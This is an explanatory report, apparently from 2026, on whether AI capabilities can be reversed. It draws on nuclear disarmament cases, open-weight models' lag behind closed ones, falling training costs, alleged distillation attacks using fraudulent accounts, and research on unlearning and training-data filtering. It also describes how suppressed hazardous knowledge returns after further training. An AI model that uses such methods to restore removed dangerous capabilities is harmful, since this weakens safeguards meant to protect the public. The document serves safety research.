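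Disarmament also needs upkeep. Ritchie thinks a state could probably rebuild its weapons if it were determined to, whatever the time and expense, and he treats complete irreversibility as an ideal that governments can approach but never reach. Some experts would remain for years after disarmament, and people working at civil reactors would keep related skills. A later government might also change its mind. Ritchie therefore wants lasting institutions to oversee disarmament. Governments created a treaty organisation and a worldwide monitoring system, for example, to support the ban on nuclear tests. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons there and to find civilian work for weapons scientists, whom other states might have hired.

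Ritchie calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear-armed state has disarmed. South Africa, which gave up a small arsenal, comes closest. The American evidence shows that parts of a nuclear weapons complex can decay against a government's wishes, but the United States kept its weapons.

### Never developed, little used or abandoned

Civil nuclear power provides cases in which governments did give something up. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, examines nuclear power as part of a series on profitable technologies that people declined to pursue. The group concludes that "Technological development is not inevitable." That sentence could refer to any of three outcomes, which have very different implications for reversal.

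Human reproductive cloning may be an example of a technology that nobody has ever developed, since nobody is known to have carried it out. Such a case would show that people can refrain from acquiring a capability, but it would provide no evidence about removing one that already exists.

Other technologies exist but are little used, at least in some places. Denmark and Ireland prohibit nuclear power, while France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from it. The United States is only a partial example. Its nuclear industry had stopped expanding by the end of the 1970s, as Bergen described, but reactors still supply about a fifth of its electricity. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and AI Impacts considers changes to the safety rules during construction especially damaging.

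Italy and Germany both abandoned nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany closed its last plants in April 2023. Governments in both countries later moved to reverse the original decision. An Italian government elected in 2008 planned new reactors, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in 2011. In Germany, Angela Merkel's government cancelled a slow phase-out adopted by the previous government, and Merkel then ordered a faster one after the Fukushima accident in Japan. These reversals support Ritchie's view that someone has to keep enforcing a decision to give up a technology.

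AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear reactors added $1.6 billion in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage each year, and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, was $0.2 billion a year. A country can therefore give up a useful technology even when the estimated costs far exceed the estimated benefits.

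In the terms used for AI, Italy and Germany reversed their deployment of nuclear power. The capability to generate it survived because engineers in France and elsewhere kept using it. The case supports the claim that political decisions can determine whether a country uses a technology, but not the stronger claim that the world can lose one.

### The selection problem

AI Impacts set out to study cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back. Because the series selects for restraint, it can show that restraint is possible but not how often attempts at it succeed. Ten successes, for example, could come from twelve attempts or from a thousand. To estimate a success rate, a researcher would have to list the attempts before looking up their outcomes.

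People who believe that every profitable technology gets built are generalising from the technologies that exist, but ideas dropped at an early stage leave few traces. Similarly, most of the well-documented nuclear weapons programmes succeeded, so a list of them probably makes the bomb look easier to acquire than it was.

Cases also differ in whether the technology has a substitute. Germany and Italy could replace nuclear electricity with electricity from coal, gas or their neighbours, and consumers would notice no difference. A country that gave up AI might have no equivalent substitute.

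### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest for AI models that already exist. Duplicating a warhead takes more fissile material, precise manufacturing and expert judgment, whereas someone who has a model's weights can copy the file perfectly, as many times as they like, without knowing how the developer trained it. MacKenzie and Spinardi give a computer program as an example of something much easier to copy than to write. Under their distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge, weights belong with explicit knowledge, which people cannot lose once enough of them have stored it.

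Ageing doesn't help much in reversing advanced AI. Nuclear warheads change through radioactive decay and corrosion, so a nuclear-armed state always needs people who can judge whether the changes matter. A file of model weights stays the same as long as someone keeps copying it, though its owner still needs working chips and compatible software to run it.

Training a new leading AI model is in some ways like building a nuclear bomb. It takes thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity, and engineers who can keep so many machines working together for a long time. If all large-scale training stopped for a generation, the engineers would retire, chip factories might turn to other products, and a later team would have to relearn part of the craft. Large training sites are also hard to hide. These features make reversal easier, and they are why some proposals would control computing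 hardware much as governments control fissile material. The parallel is imperfect because companies sell the same chips for many ordinary purposes.

It is uncertain how much of the skill of training AI is tacit, but there are reasons to expect AI skills to survive a halt better than weapons skills would. Nuclear tests are expensive, rare and destructive, whereas AI engineers can run a model thousands of times a day and train small ones on modest equipment. They could therefore stay in practice even if governments prohibited the largest projects, though they would get less practice with problems that appear only at large scale. Much of their work is also code, which can be copied as easily as weights.

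Existing models might help people rebuild the capability. In 1996 MacKenzie called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. That barrier is lower now, at least for programming. A saved copy of a model that can write and correct software could help engineers long after the people who built it had retired, whereas a stored warhead can help them only through what they learn by taking it apart.

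Published methods remain available for both nuclear weapons and AI. In August 1945 the American government released an official history of the bomb project, which showed other countries in general terms what had worked. AI researchers have published many of their training methods in far more detail, and nobody can recall those papers. Even if every copy disappeared, people would remember that large models work, which would encourage them to try again, as the bombing of Hiroshima encouraged the Soviet government to build its own bomb.

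Another difficulty in applying Ritchie's framework to AI is deciding where the complex to be dismantled begins and ends. He finds this boundary hard to draw even in Britain, where civil and military nuclear work share people and facilities. AI has hardly any such boundary, because the same chips, staff and methods can produce a translation service or a model that helps with cyberattacks. A government that dismantled everything relevant to the cyberattack model would also lose the translation service. Changing what the technology means to people would be harder too. Many people use AI for everyday tasks and would miss it, whereas few ever handle a nuclear weapon and many already regard such weapons with horror.

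The nuclear cases therefore give some evidence that a long halt could erode the ability to train the largest models, but almost none that people could lose the abilities of models whose weights are already widely held. The nuclear timetables can't be used to estimate the length of the delay, because they combine the effects of missing skills and missing materials. The time AI developers have taken to match one another's models is a better guide.

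## How fast a withdrawn capability would be rebuilt

When a company withdraws an AI model, people lose its capabilities only if no other available model has them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a general capability score. Between 5 February and 16 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each released a closed model that scored between 155 and 157, and the differences between these scores are smaller than the margin of error on each. If one of the four had withdrawn its model, its customers could have moved to a competitor's model of about the same overall ability.

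Even if every closed model disappeared, the best open-weight models would remain. Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. This lag is the closest available measure of how long withdrawing closed models could hold a capability back.

### How far open-weight models lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model released so far and found the most recent date on which no model was significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

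Benchmark scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It used a lenient rule that counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing open-weight models, published a survey in November 2026, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026). The survey puts the lag at 2 to 5 months, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The figure comes from a composite leaderboard called AI World and is a range across comparisons, not an average over time.

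The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a narrower ability, cyberattack skill, in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. On those tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February.

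The higher figure comes from simulated computer networks. In one of them, a complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from the previous November. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

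### Why the figures are not interchangeable

The three estimates overlap but don't confirm one another, because a developer can catch up in one skill and remain behind in another. AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, on which open-weight models trailed by about 7 months.

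Even two measurements of cyber skills can't be used to show a trend. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, compared with AISI's July estimate of 4 to 7 months. Epoch AI used a newer model from Z.ai and a different set of tests, and the change of tests could account for the whole difference.

The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because a lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Lags measured on release days are therefore shorter than averages over all days, such as Epoch AI's. They also vary by model; Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

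Most of the known errors make the published lags too short. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares the lag on public and private benchmarks, counting the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each of a series of scores. In its comparison, public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Part of this difference may be spurious, since private testers often use outside hosting companies, whose copies of open-weight models may perform worse than the originals.

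Closed models may also have strengths that benchmarks miss. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes them as generally more robust and useful than open-weight models with similar scores. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was only 130 days behind by Raschka's count. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used it for economically valuable work, and that open-weight models couldn't do many of the coding tasks customers pay for until mid-2026. A rebuilt capability may therefore match the original's benchmark scores before it is as useful in practice.

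A withdrawn capability may also return only to organisations with a lot of hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag for open-weight models at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that this compares models running in data centres. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, has 64 or more specialised chips. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

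Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also estimates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. This extrapolation is doubtful because developers who catch up partly by following a leader cannot expect to pass the leader at the same speed.

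These figures measure how long after a closed model's release an open-weight model matched it, not how long the open-weight model took to build. Its developers had usually begun work long before the closed model came out. If a rival's project was nearly finished when a capability was withdrawn, the capability could return within weeks. Rebuilding it would take longer than the measured lag if nobody had started.

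### The falling cost of training

Matching an existing model's capabilities takes less computation every year because researchers find better training methods and data. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell about threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a scale that combines many benchmarks and estimated a reduction of about sixfold each year, with very wide uncertainty.

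Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated from models released between 2023 and 2025 that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. He tracked the models that had reached each level with the least computation so far. His estimate therefore applies to catching up with a level already attained, as developers would when rebuilding a withdrawn model. Scher presented it as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

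Estimates of how fast AI training becomes more efficient depend heavily on which models are compared, as two examples from Epoch AI's data show. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, outscored the original GPT-4, from March 2023, with about a sixth of the training computation, an efficiency gain of nearly 3 times a year. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, with roughly one eighty-sixth of the computation. Over a full year, that pace would amount to a gain of about 3,000 times, which is not credible. Grok 4 probably used far more computation than its score required, and Epoch AI labels its estimate of that computation speculative.

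Suppose a developer spent $100 million on computation to train a model and then withdrew it. With a gain of 3 times a year, training an equally capable model three years later would cost $100 million ÷ 3³, or about $3.7 million. With a gain of 6 times a year, it would cost $100 million ÷ 6³, or about $0.46 million. The last column of the table shows when a group with $10 million to spend could afford to train such a model.

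| Yearly gain | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Time until the cost is $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | $3.7 million | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | $17 million | $0.46 million | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | $6.3 million | $24,000 | 10 months |
| 60 times | $1.7 million | $460 | 7 months |

These estimates assume that the gain and the price of computation stay constant, and that the group can obtain the improved methods, the data and enough chips. They leave out salaries and failed trial runs, which would raise the cost. If cheaper chips cut the price of computation by 30 percent a year, the $3.7 million would fall to about $1.3 million after three years.

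The bottom two rows also show that the catch-up estimates become unrealistic if extended for long, since no one will reproduce a $100 million model for $460. A large gain in one year may come from removing waste in the original training, which a developer can do only once.

### Learning from a rival's model

Part of the gain from catching up may come from distillation, the training of a student model on a teacher model's outputs. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distill its Claude models.

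These are the companies' own allegations against their competitors. Even if the number of exchanges is right, it does not show how much the student models improved, or how long their developers would have needed to make the same progress without a teacher model.

Distillation may copy some skills better than others. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it set a new high for open-weight models in offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. One reason may be that closed models refuse many requests for attack code, so a model trained on their answers would see few examples of it.

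If a company withdraws a model, competitors can't ask it new questions, but they can still train their own models on the answers they have already collected. They can also collect answers from any other closed model of similar ability. Withdrawing a single model would therefore do little to prevent distillation unless that model was well ahead of all the others and few people had used it.

### What a coordinated halt would change

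All the lags were measured while leading models stayed on sale, researchers published new methods and chips kept improving. If governments together stopped large training projects and closed the leading services, followers would lose much of this help. The lag could then exceed four months, perhaps by years.

However, a halt would have a limited effect at first, because without the closed models, people would have open-weight models roughly as capable as the closed ones of several months earlier. In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's scale, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight months apart. The halt could only delay the recovery of abilities beyond the open-weight models' level.

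The recovery time would depend on how fast training efficiency kept improving. In the example above, a group with $10 million would have to wait 2.1 years if efficiency tripled every year, or 5.7 years if the halt reduced the yearly gain to 1.5 times. If efficiency stopped improving and computation got no cheaper, the group could not afford the model without raising more money. A richer group, or a government willing to break the agreement, could pay the full $100 million immediately if it had the chips and the staff.

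Nobody has measured how far a halt would reduce the gain, but researchers could narrow the range. They could isolate the effect of distillation by training pairs of models with the same amount of computation and giving only one model in each pair a leading model's outputs. They could isolate the effect of chips by asking a team to reproduce an old model using the newest methods but only the hardware available when it came out.

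A ban on large projects would do little to slow improvements in efficiency if methods discovered in small, cheap experiments also work in large projects, but it would slow them a great deal if the most valuable methods emerge only from large projects. Researchers could also test which is the case by sorting past improvements by the size of the experiment that produced them.

Model releases may also help show how fast a capability can be rebuilt. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had recorded, and AISI said it could not predict from its July results whether open-weight models would repeat them. Researchers could compare how long followers take to match models that anyone can buy with how long they take to match models that only a few customers can use. A longer lag for the restricted models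 would suggest that access to a leader speeds up imitation, although the lag could also be longer because developers restrict the models that are hardest to copy.

Researchers could learn from a funding shortage how the lag changes when followers have fewer resources but can still study the leaders. Interconnects expects Chinese developers of open-weight models to have trouble raising money, and expects the effect on their models to appear 3 to 9 months later. Researchers would learn less about a halt lasting decades, in which engineers' tacit knowledge might also disappear, because developers have never stopped large-scale training for long enough to lose it.

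## Experiments on removing knowledge from a trained model

Instead of withdrawing a whole model, a developer can try to remove only the knowledge that makes it dangerous. *Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or skills. If unlearning worked perfectly, a company could remove detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses from its model and keep offering the model for other uses.

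### Why weights are not like a database

A hospital can delete a patient from its database by erasing a row, but a language model has no rows to erase. During training, a program has the model predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Each document affects a great many weights, each of which also reflects a great many other documents.

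*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) concludes that nobody can cleanly locate one training example in a model's weights and delete it. A developer can delete the example from the training data, which are ordinary files, but must then train a new model.

Much of the early research on unlearning responded to privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation lets people demand, with some exceptions, that companies erase their personal data. Many researchers take this to cover models trained on the data, though the legal question is still open. Retraining a large model without the erased data after every request would be expensive, so researchers looked for cheaper ways to get the same result.

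### Exact and approximate unlearning

Defining "the same result" takes some care because training is partly random. Two training runs on the same data produce different weights if, for example, the documents come in a different order. The definition therefore compares probabilities. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the part to forget, *A* the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set *S* of possible models,

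Pr[ *U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *F*) ∈ *S* ] = Pr[ *A*(*D* without *F*) ∈ *S* ].

The left side is the probability that training on everything and then unlearning *F* produces a model in *S*. The right side is the same probability for a model that never saw *F*. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference:

Pr[ *U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *F*) ∈ *S* ] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[ *A*(*D* without *F*) ∈ *S* ] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, an outcome that has a 10 percent chance under retraining has a chance of between about 9 and 11 percent after unlearning. Both definitions describe a procedure, so nobody can confirm that a model meets them just by examining its weights.

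Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a form of exact unlearning that requires less computation in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The developer splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, without sharing information between the models. To answer a question, the system combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

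Suppose a developer has a million records in 20 shards of 50,000, and that training time grows in proportion to the data, as the paper assumes. Deleting one record then takes about 5 percent as much computation as retraining on everything. Saved copies of the model can reduce this further. The developer could divide each shard into four slices, train on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving the model before adding each slice. If the record is in the last slice, the developer only has to repeat the final stage. With equal numbers of passes at each stage, that is 4 of the shard's 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of work, or 2 percent of the computation for full retraining.

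Training a separate model on each shard of the data saves less retraining as deletion requests accumulate. If 20 people with records in random shards ask for deletion at once, the developer should expect to retrain about 13 of the 20 models. With 100 requests, it would probably have to retrain all or nearly all of them. Removing a whole subject, such as virology, is harder still because texts about it would be scattered over every shard.

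The method also has drawbacks even if no one ever asks for a deletion. Each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, and *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the combined system as "an ensemble of weak learners". Bogen and colleagues add that a developer cannot apply the method to a model already trained another way, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

Researchers studying dangerous capabilities have therefore adopted a looser goal. They collect examples of the unwanted skill and of the skills they want to keep, rather than identifying every document the model should forget. They judge success by how the altered model performs and how hard it is to bring the unwanted skill back. A developer can pursue this goal by training the model to refuse, suppressing the knowledge after training, or keeping it out of the training data.

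### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but mostly leaves its knowledge in place. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites evidence that this training substantially changes the internal patterns linked to refusing but leaves the places where a model stores facts largely the same.

A common side effect is that the model also refuses harmless questions in the same field. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) tried to avoid this by placing a special marker on hazardous sentences in a further round of training. They then trained the model to predict the answers to hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse those questions when it was absent, as it is in ordinary use.

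The experiments used models from three families, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights. After the removal, the models answered about 18 percent of the hazardous questions correctly and kept 93 percent of their original performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. This was the best balance among the methods compared, and the advantage carried over to a cybersecurity test.

The method controls how a deployed model responds and, by design, leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. It therefore suits closed models much better than open-weight ones.

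### Suppressing knowledge after training

Other methods try to remove the knowledge itself by training the model further to do badly on the unwanted subject. To test whether the knowledge is gone, researchers give the altered model some new training on the subject and compare how quickly it recovers with how quickly a model that never knew the subject learns it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used relearning speed to distinguish losing an ability from no longer showing it. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost the same. When they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. An arithmetic experiment,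 with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, gave the same result.

The bilingual model's behaviour already matched the ideal almost perfectly, so crude unlearning cannot explain this result. Some trace of Korean must have survived in its weights. When the researchers instead trained a new, randomly initialised model to imitate the English-only model, it learned Korean about as slowly as the model it imitated.

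One practical method is to suppress a skill with an ordinary unlearning technique and then distill the resulting model, the teacher, into a new model, the student. This helps because the student acquires mainly what the teacher displays. The distilled models resisted relearning far better than models that had only undergone unlearning, but the outcome depended on the teacher. In the arithmetic test, one unlearning technique left a teacher with 80 percent accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3 percent on the unwanted ones. Another technique left its teacher with 62 percent on the wanted problems and 6.8 percent on the unwanted ones, and the resulting student was less robust.

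Training a new model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They set the student's starting weights to

(1 − α) × (suppressed weights) + α × β × (random noise),

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β the strength of the noise. They then distilled the suppressed model into this damaged copy. A higher α made the unlearning more durable but also made the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, the result was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It also required labels on only 0.01 percent of the training data. The saving in labelling is large, but a developer would still pay for most of a new training run.

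The results were weaker on a more realistic task. The researchers applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, and tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related subjects that serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The method made unlearning more durable but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 percent on average, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect they did too little repair, since they used text amounting to only 0.015 percent of Gemma's original training data.

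A team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported a stronger result in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), using models that divide their processing among many components, called experts. They added new experts, trained the model so that hazardous knowledge moved into them, and then removed them. On a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, this reduced accuracy on the biology part of WMDP to 32.4 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. After ordinary further training on 250 million tokens, accuracy rose to 42.8 percent. Much less knowledge returned than with any of the nine earlier methods they tried for altering a finished model. With the best of those, accuracy rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent.

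### Never teaching the knowledge

The most durable results so far come mainly from choices developers made before and during the original training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed texts related to biological threats.

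Their filter first searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", then passed any document with at least two of them to a small AI classifier, which judged whether to remove it. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computation that went into training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the main training data.

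The original WMDP biology questions were an unreliable test of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 percent. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss on unrelated subjects.

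The filtered models also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, while methods that suppress knowledge in an already trained model failed after less than a tenth as much. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text. It quickly stopped working even when the model was trained further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, while the same training had no effect on the filtered models. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own documents might therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

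A filter can be more precise if it removes single tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on medicine, a safe substitute for a dangerous subject, with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the matching unfiltered model used about a thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

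Even a large gap in a model's knowledge may take little training to close. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, counted how many tokens of medical articles a filtered model needed to train on before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered one. They compared existing methods with a new one that filters the data and, at regular intervals during training, also trains the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

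| Method | Tokens needed, model with 113 million weights | Tokens needed, model with 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then suppression after training | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the larger model, suppressing the knowledge during training made it about 20 times harder to recover than document filtering alone did, and this advantage grew with model size. Recovery was still easy in absolute terms. It took 2.09 million tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of the about 20 billion tokens used in the model's original training.

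These numbers are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests measure different things. A model may get better at predicting medical articles partly by learning their style and vocabulary, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of particular facts. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the training and tested their model on medical questions instead, it remained worse at medicine than the document-filtered model. By the end, however, it was no longer worse than the token-filtered model, so the factor of 20 probably overstates how much longer the method would keep a model from learning medical facts.

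Filtering also gives every user a model with the same knowledge removed, though a vaccine researcher may need the virology that the developer wants to keep from everyone else. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with a separate module for each sensitive subject, so the developer can switch off a subject by disabling its module. They tested virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in a model with 800 million weights, and examined how the method scaled in models with up to 5 billion. The results were close to those of training a separate filtered model for each kind of user, and with five kinds of user the method needed a fifth of the training compute.

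The developer can easily reverse this kind of removal, which is useful for serving trusted customers, but so could anyone else who had the modules, so the developer would have to delete them before publishing the weights. Roland and colleagues tested durability with only about half a million tokens of further training. They expect the model to partly recover the knowledge with substantially more, as they would expect of a filtered model.

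### Where filtering is likely to fail

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful replies. They suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to produce an insult, whereas a detailed scientific fact usually comes from a small set of documents. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one, so missing knowledge doesn't necessarily make refusal harder to learn.

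Some harmful skills are also hard to separate from useful ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that attacking and defending computer systems draw on much of the same knowledge. It leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need much more thorough filtering of their training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that filters make mistakes and can lower the quality of the data.

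Storing knowledge in removable parts of a model may reduce the damage from labelling mistakes. In Roland and colleagues' experiments with partly labelled data, their modules removed capabilities far better than filtering did. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a related method was similarly robust to wrong labels when used to remove biology learned from Wikipedia.

No experiment has yet settled how removing knowledge works in the largest models. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were much less capable than leading systems, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the general science it had kept.

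### What removal cannot control

Bogen and colleagues argue that people confuse three goals: removing information from a model, preventing certain outputs, and preventing harmful use. Achieving one does not guarantee the others.

Excluding material from a model's training data may not stop the model from producing something similar. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include personal photographs in which the character appeared, and the model can still draw something very like him. A developer could try to prevent this by removing more pictures, but it is hard to know where to stop. In chemistry, a model could derive the formulas of some poisons from school-level material, so removing that knowledge completely might require removing much of the school curriculum.

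Preventing an output does not remove the information behind it. A filter that blocks pictures of Mickey Mouse needs some way of recognising him, so the complete system still contains information about him even if the image generator does not.

Neither measure controls what people do with the answers they get. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule but does not fully understand it. A model might explain the difficult steps, or supply one missing detail that is harmless by itself. It could do this even if its developer had removed every such recipe from the training data.

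*Deep Ignorance* provides some experimental support for this argument. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models scientific abstracts and asked questions about them, and the models answered well despite never having learned the subject. Circuit breaking made such answers less likely, so it complements filtering. No defence the researchers tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

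### Whether partial removal is still worthwhile

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a user who can find the dangerous text could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is persuasive if the user lacks the information, but less so for Bogen and colleagues' user, who has the recipe but doesn't understand it. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases, because the researchers chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand. A better test would measure how much a filtered model helps people with a text they can't understand on their own.

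A safeguard can still reduce misuse without making it impossible. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens of further training is not much, and that anyone able to do a little further training could probably afford more. Their own tests took less than a day on two specialised chips. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle. WMDP's questions and texts, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to create, and assembling dangerous material could take rarer expertise. They therefore suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable help from experts. They add that nobody has properly measured how the effort spent on such material affects the result.

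This extra cost would deter a curious amateur much more than a government laboratory. It also protects less than it appears to, because one capable group could restore the knowledge and publish the altered model for everyone else to download. Bogen and colleagues still regard unlearning as one tool among several, with limited benefits, but they object to claims that it can produce a model able to do everything except one dangerous thing.

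Even a perfect removal would affect only the model that the developer altered. A company with a closed model can replace the old version on all its servers, though any backup it keeps still contains the knowledge. When researchers in Shanghai cut hazardous experts out of Qwen3.5, the copies already on other people's machines did not change. Filtering training data cannot help with existing models, because it has to happen before training. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models and the unfiltered comparison model for other researchers to study, and anyone can download them.

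## What happened to models whose weights were released or leaked

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) states that once the public can download a model, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

### Why nobody can recall the copies

The developer starts to lose control of a model's weights with the first download. The site that hosts the weights can count downloads but not surviving copies. One person may download a model a hundred times, and another may share a single download with a whole laboratory.

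Some downloaders then repost the weights, on the same site or a different one. They may also share them through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file send pieces of it to one another. A website can delete a page that offers the weights, but files shared through BitTorrent are stored on users' own computers, so there is no central copy to delete.

Other people keep private copies of the weights. A web search can't find a file on a disconnected hard drive, and the drive's owner can post the file again years after the last public copy disappears.

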